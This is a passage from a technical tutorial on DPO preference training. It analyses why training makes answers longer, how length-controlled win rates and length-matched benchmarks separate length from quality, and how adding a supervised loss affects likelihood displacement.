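Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. At β = 0.1, an answer of 400 tokens has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 400 × 0.05 = 2.0, and one of 100 tokens has 0.5. The longer answer's reward is four times as large only because it has four times as many tokens. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20; if it is the rejected one, the margin is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70.

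Lu and colleagues are right, in this example, that the reward is overestimated when the chosen answer is longer. They conclude that such pairs contribute more to training, but this doesn't follow. A pair's weight in the gradient is β·σ(−margin), which falls as the margin grows, so an inflated margin gives the pair less weight.

Length can still affect training through the number of tokens. A pair with a 400-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one pushes the probabilities of 400 tokens up and 100 down, while a pair with the lengths reversed pushes 100 up and 400 down. If the data contain equal numbers of both, with similar texts, these effects roughly cancel on the first step. So summing over tokens doesn't by itself favour long answers at the start, but it lets any length bias in the labels act at every token.

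Later in training the weights differ between pairs, and then the sign of the log-ratios matters. In practice the log-ratios of chosen answers are often negative. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat an explanation for this: developers usually train the reference model on the chosen answers first, so moving away from it tends to make those answers less probable. Take a model whose log-ratios average −0.05 per token on chosen answers and −0.10 on rejected ones. It has learned the right preference, token for token. The table compares it with the earlier example, at β = 0.1:

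| Log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Chosen 400 tokens, rejected 100 | Chosen 100 tokens, rejected 400 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05, +0.05 | margin 1.5, σ(−margin) 0.18 | margin −1.5, σ(−margin) 0.82 |
| −0.05, −0.10 | margin −1.0, σ(−margin) 0.73 | margin 3.5, σ(−margin) 0.03 |

In the bottom row, the loss still treats the pair with the longer chosen answer as misordered and gives it about 25 times the weight of the other pair. Training then mostly makes long chosen answers more likely and short rejected ones less likely, which would make the model wordier even if the data held equal numbers of both kinds of pair. In the top row, the pair with the shorter chosen answer gets more weight, which would slow the lengthening.

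*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports the pattern in the bottom row. On 1,000 random pairs, the DPO loss was large where the chosen answer was longer and small where it was shorter. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' account, in which an overestimated margin would make the loss small where the chosen answer is longer. Both papers conclude that DPO favours verbosity, but they can't both be right about why. They may differ because the log-ratios had different signs in their runs.

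The derivation by Liu and colleagues has a different problem. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that the sizes of the derivatives are in inverse proportion to those probabilities:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}$$

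The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to an answer's log-probability has the same size, β·σ(−margin), for both answers in a pair, with opposite signs. One argument that DPO favours raising long chosen answers instead uses the derivative with respect to probability, which is larger for a longer answer because that answer is usually less probable. The formula is correct, but with log-probabilities of −200 and −100, the ratio between the two derivatives is about 10⁴³, and no training run shows an imbalance like that. Training changes the model's parameters, which act on each token's log-probability, so the derivative with respect to log-probability is the relevant one. It equals the derivative with respect to probability multiplied by the answer's probability, which cancels the longer answer's supposed advantage.

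Liu and colleagues also show that the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities depends heavily on their difference in length. This would be true of an untrained model too. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which depend on length in the same way, so the effect cancels exactly at the start of training. If summing log-probabilities over tokens explains the longer answers, it must do so through the log-ratios that build up afterwards.

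### When the shorter answer is the chosen one

Liu and colleagues claim that DPO makes the model verbose even when the chosen answer in a pair is the shorter one. In their view, DPO then mainly makes the long rejected answer less likely, without making the short chosen one more likely. If they are right, the labels don't determine whether answers get longer or shorter. A direct test would be to train a model with plain DPO on such pairs alone and measure how long its answers become.

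Lu and colleagues came close to running that test. They trained Tulu2-13B separately on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They repeated the runs with SamPO, their version of the loss, which counts the same number of tokens from both answers. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks and the score on one of them, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Before preference training, the model scored 49.7 on average and 37.2 on IFEval.

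| Training pairs | DPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, average | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen always longer | 51.0 | 37.9 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.6 | 6.0 | 49.7 | 33.9 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 44.1 |

Plain DPO on pairs with a shorter chosen answer badly damaged the model. The paper reports reward curves and benchmark scores for these runs but no answer lengths, so we can't tell how the answers failed. An IFEval score of 6 could come from answers cut down to almost nothing, as the label calculation would predict for a strong preference for brevity, or from endless repetition, which would support Liu and colleagues.

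The comparison with SamPO is more informative because it used the same pairs and labels and changed only how tokens were counted. Most of the damage disappeared, so it must have come through the summed log-ratios. This doesn't show that the sum is a separate cause, because counting equal numbers of tokens also hides most of the length difference in the labels. Selecting pairs by length may also have changed the mix of prompts, or how much better the chosen answers were than the rejected ones, which would affect comparisons between the subsets.

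The closest thing to evidence for the claim is an ablation by Liu and colleagues on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Their method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. They applied this discount to both answers, to the chosen one only, or to the rejected one only:

| Discount applied to | AlpacaEval 2 (tokens) | MT-Bench (tokens) | Arena-Hard (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
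| Neither (plain DPO) | 393 | 323 | 560 |
| Chosen answer only | 352 | 302 | 526 |
| Rejected answer only | 351 | 283 | 523 |
| Both | 308 | 247 | 485 |
| Model before DPO | 326 | 255 | 470 |

The discount in the rejected-only row applies only to pairs in which the rejected answer is longer, where it weakens the push against the extra tokens. Answers became about 7% to 12% shorter, whereas they should have become longer if that push had been teaching the model to be brief. This suggests that plain DPO learns some verbosity from these pairs, as Liu and colleagues claim, although the result comes from one model and the discount also changes how much weight each pair gets.

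Training may lengthen answers by making the model less likely to write the end token, which marks where an answer stops. When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, it also lowers the probability of that answer's end token. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran into an extreme version of this problem. They train on a model's own answers, many of which are factually correct, and reverse the preference in those pairs, so in most pairs training lowers the probability of the reference answer from the dataset. When the loss included end tokens, the model repeated itself endlessly, and they had to leave those tokens out.

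Ordinary DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer's end token in the same pair, which offsets at least part of this. When the rejected answer is longer, the discount reduces the weight on its end token but leaves the chosen answer's end token at full weight. This might be why the answers became shorter, but it is a guess.

### Beyond the data

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contain two contradictory pairs: A beats B in one, and B beats A in the other. C appears in neither. A model that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does a model that puts nearly all its probability on C and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

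They then trained a small neural network on a toy version of text generation with one preference pair. They first used supervised training on the preferred sequence, then applied DPO or one of two related losses to the pair. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

This argument doesn't explain why the unseen answers would be longer rather than shorter. The labels are the most likely source of the bias towards length. If a model learns from 80-token answers to continue a little more often, it probably extrapolates that habit to 300 tokens, where there are few pairs to correct it. The fixed-chance calculation for HH is based on this assumption, which is why it predicts more lengthening than the bell curve does.

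Park and colleagues looked for extrapolation in the implicit reward itself. The reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance (the R² of a linear regression) on answers written by the trained models. They conclude that DPO exploits a length preference that appears outside the training data.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the correlation arises automatically. When a model writes its own answers, it tends to pick tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. The log-ratio per token is therefore positive on average (this average is the KL divergence), and the implicit reward sums these log-ratios, so it tends to be higher for longer answers. Suppose that answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 70, and that the log-ratio averages 0.03 per token. If training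 has changed the model only slightly, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice its average. If tokens also vary independently, length explains about 42% of the variance in the implicit reward, even when the model has no preference for length.

The results offer slight evidence of this. The 30–46% range includes models that Park and colleagues trained with an explicit length penalty, whose answers were only mildly longer than the SFT model's, so a high R² can evidently occur with little lengthening. The answer lengths are better evidence of extrapolation, since plain DPO produced answers whose lengths were well outside the range of the data.

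Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of regression for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using each model's own summaries. Length explained much more of the log-ratio in the smallest model than in the other two. It also explained more in models that had stayed closer to the reference model. The automatic correlation should weaken as the log-ratios shrink, so it doesn't account for this second result. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to move away from the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length. Length can explain a larger share of a smaller change, so this is consistent with the finding that a smaller β gives longer answers.

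Liu and colleagues found something similar across model families. Their length sensitivity coefficient is one minus the discount factor that gave the best results with LD-DPO, where a factor of 1 means plain DPO. The coefficient was 0.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and somewhat higher for the versions with only SFT. They take this to mean that stronger models are less sensitive to length. But the coefficient depends on which model scored best on the benchmarks, so it also reflects how their judge scores long answers.

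### Telling the causes apart in one's own run

The most useful experiment varies the pairs and the loss separately. It needs a second set of pairs, balanced so that each pair whose chosen answer is longer than the rejected one is matched by a pair whose chosen answer is shorter by about the same amount. It also needs a second loss that averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it. Lu and colleagues multiply that average by the mean length of the two answers, which keeps the rewards on the usual scale so that β can stay the same. Every run should use the same starting model, prompts and number of steps.

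| Pairs | Loss | What it would mean if answers still grew |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Summed | The baseline: any of the causes |
| Balanced | Summed | A lean in the labels isn't necessary |
| Original | Averaged | Summing isn't necessary |
| Balanced | Averaged | Something else is at work, such as extrapolation from a feature that goes with length |

If balancing the pairs stops the lengthening, the labels were pushing the model towards longer answers, though the sum may also have contributed. If balancing doesn't stop it but averaging does, the sum is the more likely cause. A further run could keep the original pairs but choose the preferred answer in each by coin toss. Labels assigned this way don't systematically favour longer answers, so any consistent lengthening over several random seeds must come from the loss or from extrapolation. Each of these runs can be short if the lengthening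 appears as early as it did for Park and colleagues.

One check that needs no extra training is to plot the margin and the log-ratio per token separately for pairs with longer chosen answers and pairs with shorter ones. If the log-ratios are negative and the pairs with longer chosen answers keep the lower margins, the run matches the bottom row of the weights table, and summing the log-ratios over tokens is probably contributing to the longer answers.

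A developer can test for extrapolation by comparing the implicit rewards of equally good answers that differ in length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) constructs pairs of this kind for training. It alters superficial features of a chosen answer while roughly keeping its substance, then randomly marks one of the two versions as chosen. For the test, a developer could pad some answers to lengths within the range of the data and others far beyond it. A reward gap that is near zero inside the range and clearly positive outside it would suggest extrapolation, while a gap in both places would suggest that the model learned the preference from the pairs themselves. Because the trained model did not write these answers, they avoid most of the automatic correlation that affects its own.

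It also helps to save answers to a fixed set of prompts every few per cent of an epoch and count how many hit the generation cap. If answers average 250 tokens under a cap of 256, some might have run to thousands without it. Reading a few of the longest ones will show whether the model is adding detail or repeating itself. If it is repeating itself, the next thing to check is the probability it gives the end token at the points where the reference model would have stopped.

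## Measuring length and quality separately

A model's win rate can rise after preference training because its answers are better, longer, or both. Telling these effects apart takes several measurements, starting before training begins.

### What to record

The first step is to measure the pairs. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, plots the distribution of the length gap between chosen and rejected answers, and marks the model's length limit on a plot of total lengths. The limit matters because training code often cuts sequences that exceed it. A chosen answer cut this way loses its end token, so it trains the model to keep writing without showing it where to stop.

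Next, the starting model answers a few hundred held-out prompts from the same source as the pairs. Every later checkpoint answers the same prompts with the same settings. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, allowed every model 4,096 new tokens and fixed the settings that control randomness. At each checkpoint, it is worth recording:

- The mean, median and standard deviation of answer length in tokens, beside the same figures for the chosen and rejected answers.
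- The share of answers that hit the token limit.
- The divergence from the reference model, both per answer and per token, because longer answers alone raise the per-answer figure.
- The log-probability of chosen answers in held-out pairs, per token, which can fall while the DPO margin grows.
- Accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or code with tests.

### The length-controlled win rate

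AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each one with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. To adjust it for length, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

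$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and φ is the effect of length on the verdicts for this model. $|y_m| - |y_b|$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length counts for less once the difference is large. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which comes from a joint fit over all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores.

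The length-controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages what remains:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

For an instruction with θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and no difficulty term, if the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. The predicted chance of winning is then σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

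The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to game by changing answer length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so it is only suggestive.

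For weaker models, the same prompts still change the adjusted score a lot. An older version of GPT-4 scored between 9.4% and 23.2% raw, a range of 13.8 points, and between 21.6% and 33.8% with length control, a range of 12.2. The range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew from 5.4 points to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues report a large reduction because they divide the spread by the average win rate, which is higher after the adjustment. Not all of the remaining spread is bias, since a more detailed answer can be better.

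Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, provide another way to check the adjustment. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions at five requested lengths, and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which average 364 words:

| Requested length (words) | Actual mean (words) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
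| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The adjusted figures are much flatter up to 800 words. Beyond that, the length-controlled win rate drops by 18 points and the raw one by 4. The longest answers may be worse, but the regression may also be failing. If nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, the length term is almost constant across instructions, and the regression can hardly distinguish it from θ. This measure therefore needs particular caution when a model's answers have become extremely long.

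Extremely short answers can also inflate the length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

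### Reading the two win rates together

The invented run below puts the two win rates beside most of the checkpoint measurements. The baseline's answers average 450 tokens.

| | Starting model | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer (tokens) | 300 | 450 | 620 |
| Median answer (tokens) | 270 | 400 | 470 |
| Answers cut off at 2,048 tokens | 0% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Divergence per answer | 0 | 13.5 | 24.8 |
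| Divergence per token | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Log-probability of chosen answers, per token | −0.90 | −0.93 | −1.02 |
| Maths accuracy | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Raw win rate | 16% | 27% | 33% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 22% | 27% | 26% |

Up to the early checkpoint, the raw win rate rises by 11 points and the length-controlled win rate by 5. The model has improved, but roughly half of the raw gain is associated with longer answers. After that, the raw win rate rises another 6 points while the length-controlled one falls by 1, so the later training seems to have done little except lengthen answers. The mean length also rises further above the median, which suggests that a minority of answers have become very long. Some of the fall in maths accuracy could come from cut-off answers, because an answer that ends before giving its result counts as wrong.

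A gap between the two win rates within one column reflects answer length relative to the *baseline*. The starting model scores higher with length control because its answers are shorter than the baseline's, so its gap is not evidence of what training did. The change from one checkpoint to the next is more informative about the effect of training.

Even that change can't replace token counts, because the size of the gap depends on φ as well as on length. In the earlier calculation, with φ = 0.8, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gave win rates of 55% raw and 40% adjusted. An answer two standard deviations longer gives the same win rates with φ = 0.63. If the standard deviation is 150 tokens, the first answer is 150 tokens longer than the baseline's and the second is 300 tokens longer.

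### AdapAlpaca and the Tülu 2 results

Another approach is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues turned their five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers into a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, which matches each of the tested model's answers with a reference answer from the same length range. If the model writes 250 words, for example, the reference answer comes from the 200–400 word set. The judge then compares the two as usual.

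They ran both benchmarks on Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO:

| Model | Mean words | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 |

With length matched, 68% of the gain in win rate from DPO remained at 7B, 79% at 13B and 84% at 70B, measured in percentage points. Percentage points are a poor scale here because the win rates are close to zero and the models start higher on AdapAlpaca. In log-odds, the scale on which Bradley-Terry rewards are added and subtracted, 53%, 56% and 67% of the gain remained, so length accounts for a third to nearly a half of it.

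These shares are rough. With 805 instructions, each gain has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.7 points, assuming the runs are independent, and the two benchmarks differ by only about 1.4 to 1.5 points at each size. The difference is in the same direction at all three sizes, which is slight evidence that it is real, but the runs share the same prompts, so the three results are not independent.

The matching is also coarse. An answer that grows from 190 words to 210 moves from a set of references averaging 146 words to one averaging 355. Many Tülu 2 answers probably changed sets this way, since the models averaged around 200 words before DPO. They were then compared with references that were harder to beat, so AdapAlpaca could understate the improvement. Within a set, the bias is towards overstating it, because an answer can grow from 210 words to 390 and still be compared with the same reference.

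Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people working in the tech industry to compare answers. On AdapAlpaca, the win rates from GPT-4's judgements were within about one percentage point of the human win rates. On the ordinary benchmark, length-controlled win rates were much further from the human ratings. When GPT-4 wrote concisely, people preferred its answers 10.8% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. These two figures should differ, because the raters saw answers of unequal length, whereas length control estimates the win rate at equal lengths. Hu and colleagues nevertheless treat the gap as a fault in length control.

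Human ratings on the length-matched pairs make a fairer comparison. GPT-4's concise answers had a human win rate of 29.6%, not far from the length-controlled rate of 35.2%. For concise answers from Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, however, the human win rates were 7.2% and 8.6%, while the length-controlled rates were 25.7% and 31.0%. Length control may therefore score concise answers too high. Coarse matching could explain some of the gap, because a 50-word answer is still compared with a reference from the set averaging 146 words.

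### Why longer answers win

Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage of longer answers to the information they contain. They split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. They measure information mass with an entropy calculation, and it tends to grow with length.

The simplest test was to paste GPT-4's answer three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Asking for broad, unrelated detail also lowered the win rate, while asking for a thorough answer that covered the relevant points raised it. A prompt that asked for relevance, logic and detail together raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.2%.

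This is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't simply count words, but it doesn't show that the extra information is useful to the reader. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of almost 600 words, and people preferred a much shorter one.

Judges can also favour informative answers over correct ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that judge answers to questions about images. In 32% of the original pairs, the more informative answer was the wrong one, and the judges were right over 65% of the time. Their accuracy dropped to slightly above chance when that share was raised to 50%. In preference training, a model could therefore win by adding plausible but false detail, and matching lengths would catch only some of it.

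### When the same judge labels and evaluates

When the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the trained model, the evaluation can repeat the errors in the labels. For example, if a judge favours confident answers with bullet points, it marks them as chosen, DPO trains the model to write more of them, and the judge then scores the model highly. This could have happened with Zephyr, where GPT-4 produced both the training labels and the benchmark scores. Length control removes only the part of the shared error that goes with length. The AlpacaEval leaderboard also carries a warning that its judge may favour models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs.

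One check is to repeat the evaluation with a different judge. Dubois and colleagues used three judges, and all of them ranked the five tested models in the same order, but the scores varied widely. Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself as judge. Agreement on the ranking of very different models is therefore weak evidence that a judge can reliably detect whether DPO improved one model by 5 points.

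A second judge can also have the same bias towards longer answers as the first. Of the judges Soumik tested, Llama and both Gemini models favoured padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. A developer who labels with Gemini would learn more about the effect of length by evaluating with GPT-4o or Claude, after checking that judge's bias with the actual evaluation prompt.

Human ratings are slower but don't depend on the labelling judge. Four hundred comparisons give a 95% interval of about ±5 points around a win rate of 50%, enough to confirm a large gain but not a small one. People can also rate a sample of answers to check the judge, as *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) did on a five-point scale. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scored GPT-4o's answers 0.21 points higher than people did, and the paper's own trained model 0.21 points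 lower. Correlations between length and score were weak (at most 0.15), so a check on length alone would have missed these differences.

Human raters also prefer longer answers, so it helps to show them pairs of similar length, or to record lengths and adjust for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports further problems with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote: some companies privately tested models and published scores selectively, and unequal access to the Arena's data allowed overfitting.

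Tasks with known answers don't need a judge, since a program can check the final number or run the tests. They don't measure whether an explanation is clear or an email has the right tone. But if the labelling judge's scores rise sharply while a second judge's scores, human ratings and maths accuracy barely improve, the model has most likely learned the labelling judge's preferences.

### How evaluators control for length in 2026

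DPO research still uses AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, for example in *SP^2DPO* (January 2026). Rankings based on human votes use a similar regression. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and markdown to the Bradley-Terry model that produces Chatbot Arena's scores. Their length feature divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 gives 0.02, and 20 against 40 gives 0.33. Length had the largest effect of the style features. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini down in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up.

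Li and colleagues warn that another factor, such as working through a reasoning problem step by step, can make an answer both longer and better. The regression's estimate of the effect of length may then include improvement that came from the reasoning. The same applies to AlpacaEval.

The site, now called Arena, still uses added features to control for style, according to its *FAQ*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in some of its votes, one of them towards the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time.

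Some benchmarks adjust a score instead of a win rate. HealthBench, from OpenAI, grades answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page ranks models by a length-adjusted score where one is available. Its top entry in June 2026, a preview of GPT-5.6, had a raw score of 55.6, an adjusted score of 57.0 and a mean answer length of 1,764 characters. Publishing the mean length beside both scores means readers don't have to infer it from the adjustment.

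## Adding a supervised loss to the preference loss

DPO alone does little to control answers outside the pairs, and a supervised loss is the simplest way to add some control. For each prompt, the developer picks a target text, usually the chosen answer, and the loss penalises the model for giving that text a low probability. Developers usually add the loss to stop good answers from becoming less likely. Any effect on length is a side effect, and its size and direction depend on how long the target texts are and how heavily the loss is weighted.

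### The combined loss and its gradient

With $y_s$ for the target text and λ for the weight, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)\big]$$

For a single pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss has the weight β·σ(−m) on both answers, with opposite signs. If the target is the chosen answer, the two terms that contain it combine:

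$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\big(\beta\sigma(-m) + \lambda\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \; + \; \beta\sigma(-m)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

Gradient descent pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with strength β·σ(−m) + λ and the rejected answer's down with strength β·σ(−m). As the margin m grows, the DPO term β·σ(−m) shrinks while the supervised term λ stays constant.

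In the earlier pair, β was 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability was −112 and the margin was 1.2. With λ = 0.005, the supervised term increases the push on the chosen answer from 0.023 to 0.028 and leaves the push on the rejected one at 0.023. The DPO loss was the same, 0.26, when the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen to −125 and the rejected answer's had fallen by the same amount. The supervised term adds 0.56 to the loss in the first case and 0.625 in the second, so the combined loss differs between them.

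Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, say the main advantage of adding the supervised term is its lasting push, which can keep raising the chosen answer's probability after the rejected one's has fallen almost to zero. (Their printed loss has the wrong sign on the supervised term, but the gradient is right.) The push can matter well before that point. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, describe pairs for which the reference model prefers the rejected answer. On these pairs, DPO's push fades once the model has improved on the reference, even if the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. They found that even the best of several Llama-3-8B reference models preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Some of that 45% may only reflect length, because a longer chosen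 answer tends to have a lower total log-probability than a shorter rejected one.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of LD-DPO, named the combined method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They argue that adjusting β can't replace the supervised loss, because β changes only the size of the DPO gradient and not its direction. This is true for a single pair, but over a batch β also changes the relative weight of each pair, which affects the direction of the total gradient. Still, no value of β adds a gradient term that acts on the chosen answer alone.

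Adding a supervised loss to preference training predates DPO. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with reinforcement learning plus a loss on ordinary pretraining text, so that the model would not lose general ability. SLiC-HF (2023) combined a supervised loss with a ranking loss that drops to zero once the chosen answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set amount, leaving only the supervised loss. CPO (2024) removed the reference model from the DPO loss and added the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer. ORPO (2024) merged supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. DPO-Positive (2024) added a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ORPO and DPO-Positive are similar to RPO, and present a theory of why the supervised loss helps as their contribution.

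### Why the chosen answer becomes less probable

The chosen answer's log-probability often falls during DPO, even though the loss pushes it up. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers in held-out pairs fell after DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) examined all 92,900 chosen summaries in a TL;DR training set. After one epoch of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a significant share had become much less probable, and further training made this worse.

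One explanation, mentioned earlier, is that developers usually train the reference model on the chosen answers first. If that training reproduces their distribution, the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model makes the chosen answers less probable on average. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) makes this argument and tests it. When SFT on the chosen answers came first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during DPO. Without SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen answers stayed above zero.

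This can't be the only cause. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, trained small code models on 2,500 pairs. Every 100 steps, they measured the log-probabilities of the answers in 500 of those pairs, and of variants of those answers. DPO made the chosen answers less probable whether or not the models had gone through SFT first.

The other cause is that one set of parameters produces both answers. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $w$ for β·σ(−m). A small gradient step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

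$$(w + \lambda)\,\|g_c\|^2 \; - \; w\, g_c \cdot g_r$$

The second term measures interference. Two answers to the same prompt share many words and patterns, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer tends to lower that of the chosen one too. Under plain DPO (λ = 0), the chosen answer's probability falls whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. This can only happen if the rejected answer has the larger gradient, which is more likely when it is longer than the chosen one.

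Suppose $\|g_c\|^2$ is 1 and $g_c \cdot g_r$ is 1.2. At the start of training with β = 0.1, $w$ is 0.05 and plain DPO changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, in units of the learning rate. Adding a supervised loss with weight λ = 0.005 halves this fall. When the margin reaches 1.1, $w$ has dropped to 0.025 and the two effects cancel, after which the log-probability rises. So a small supervised loss may first slow the fall and only later reverse it.

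Yan and colleagues offer a different account, based on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative for that answer grows without limit while the derivative for the chosen answer vanishes. They conclude that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected answers. This argument has the same weakness as the derivation behind LD-DPO, because training acts on log-probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to those are equal in size. In their own appendix, they find that the two answers' gradients are also similar in size for single tokens. Their argument about interference is more convincing.

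Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that the supervised loss helps. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without it, and both gave the chosen answers a notably higher log-probability when it was included. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability was largely absent in its runs, which combined a length-normalised DPO loss with a supervised term. All of its runs included the term, so they can't show that the term was responsible.

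Researchers disagree about where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues think it spreads over answers outside the data. Yin and colleagues found that it concentrates on whatever was already most likely under the model. On either account, much of it can go to answers other than the two in the pair.

### One pair and an answer outside it

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a dataset containing one pair, in which *a* beats *b*. The reference model gives *a* and *b* the same probability, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their new probabilities:

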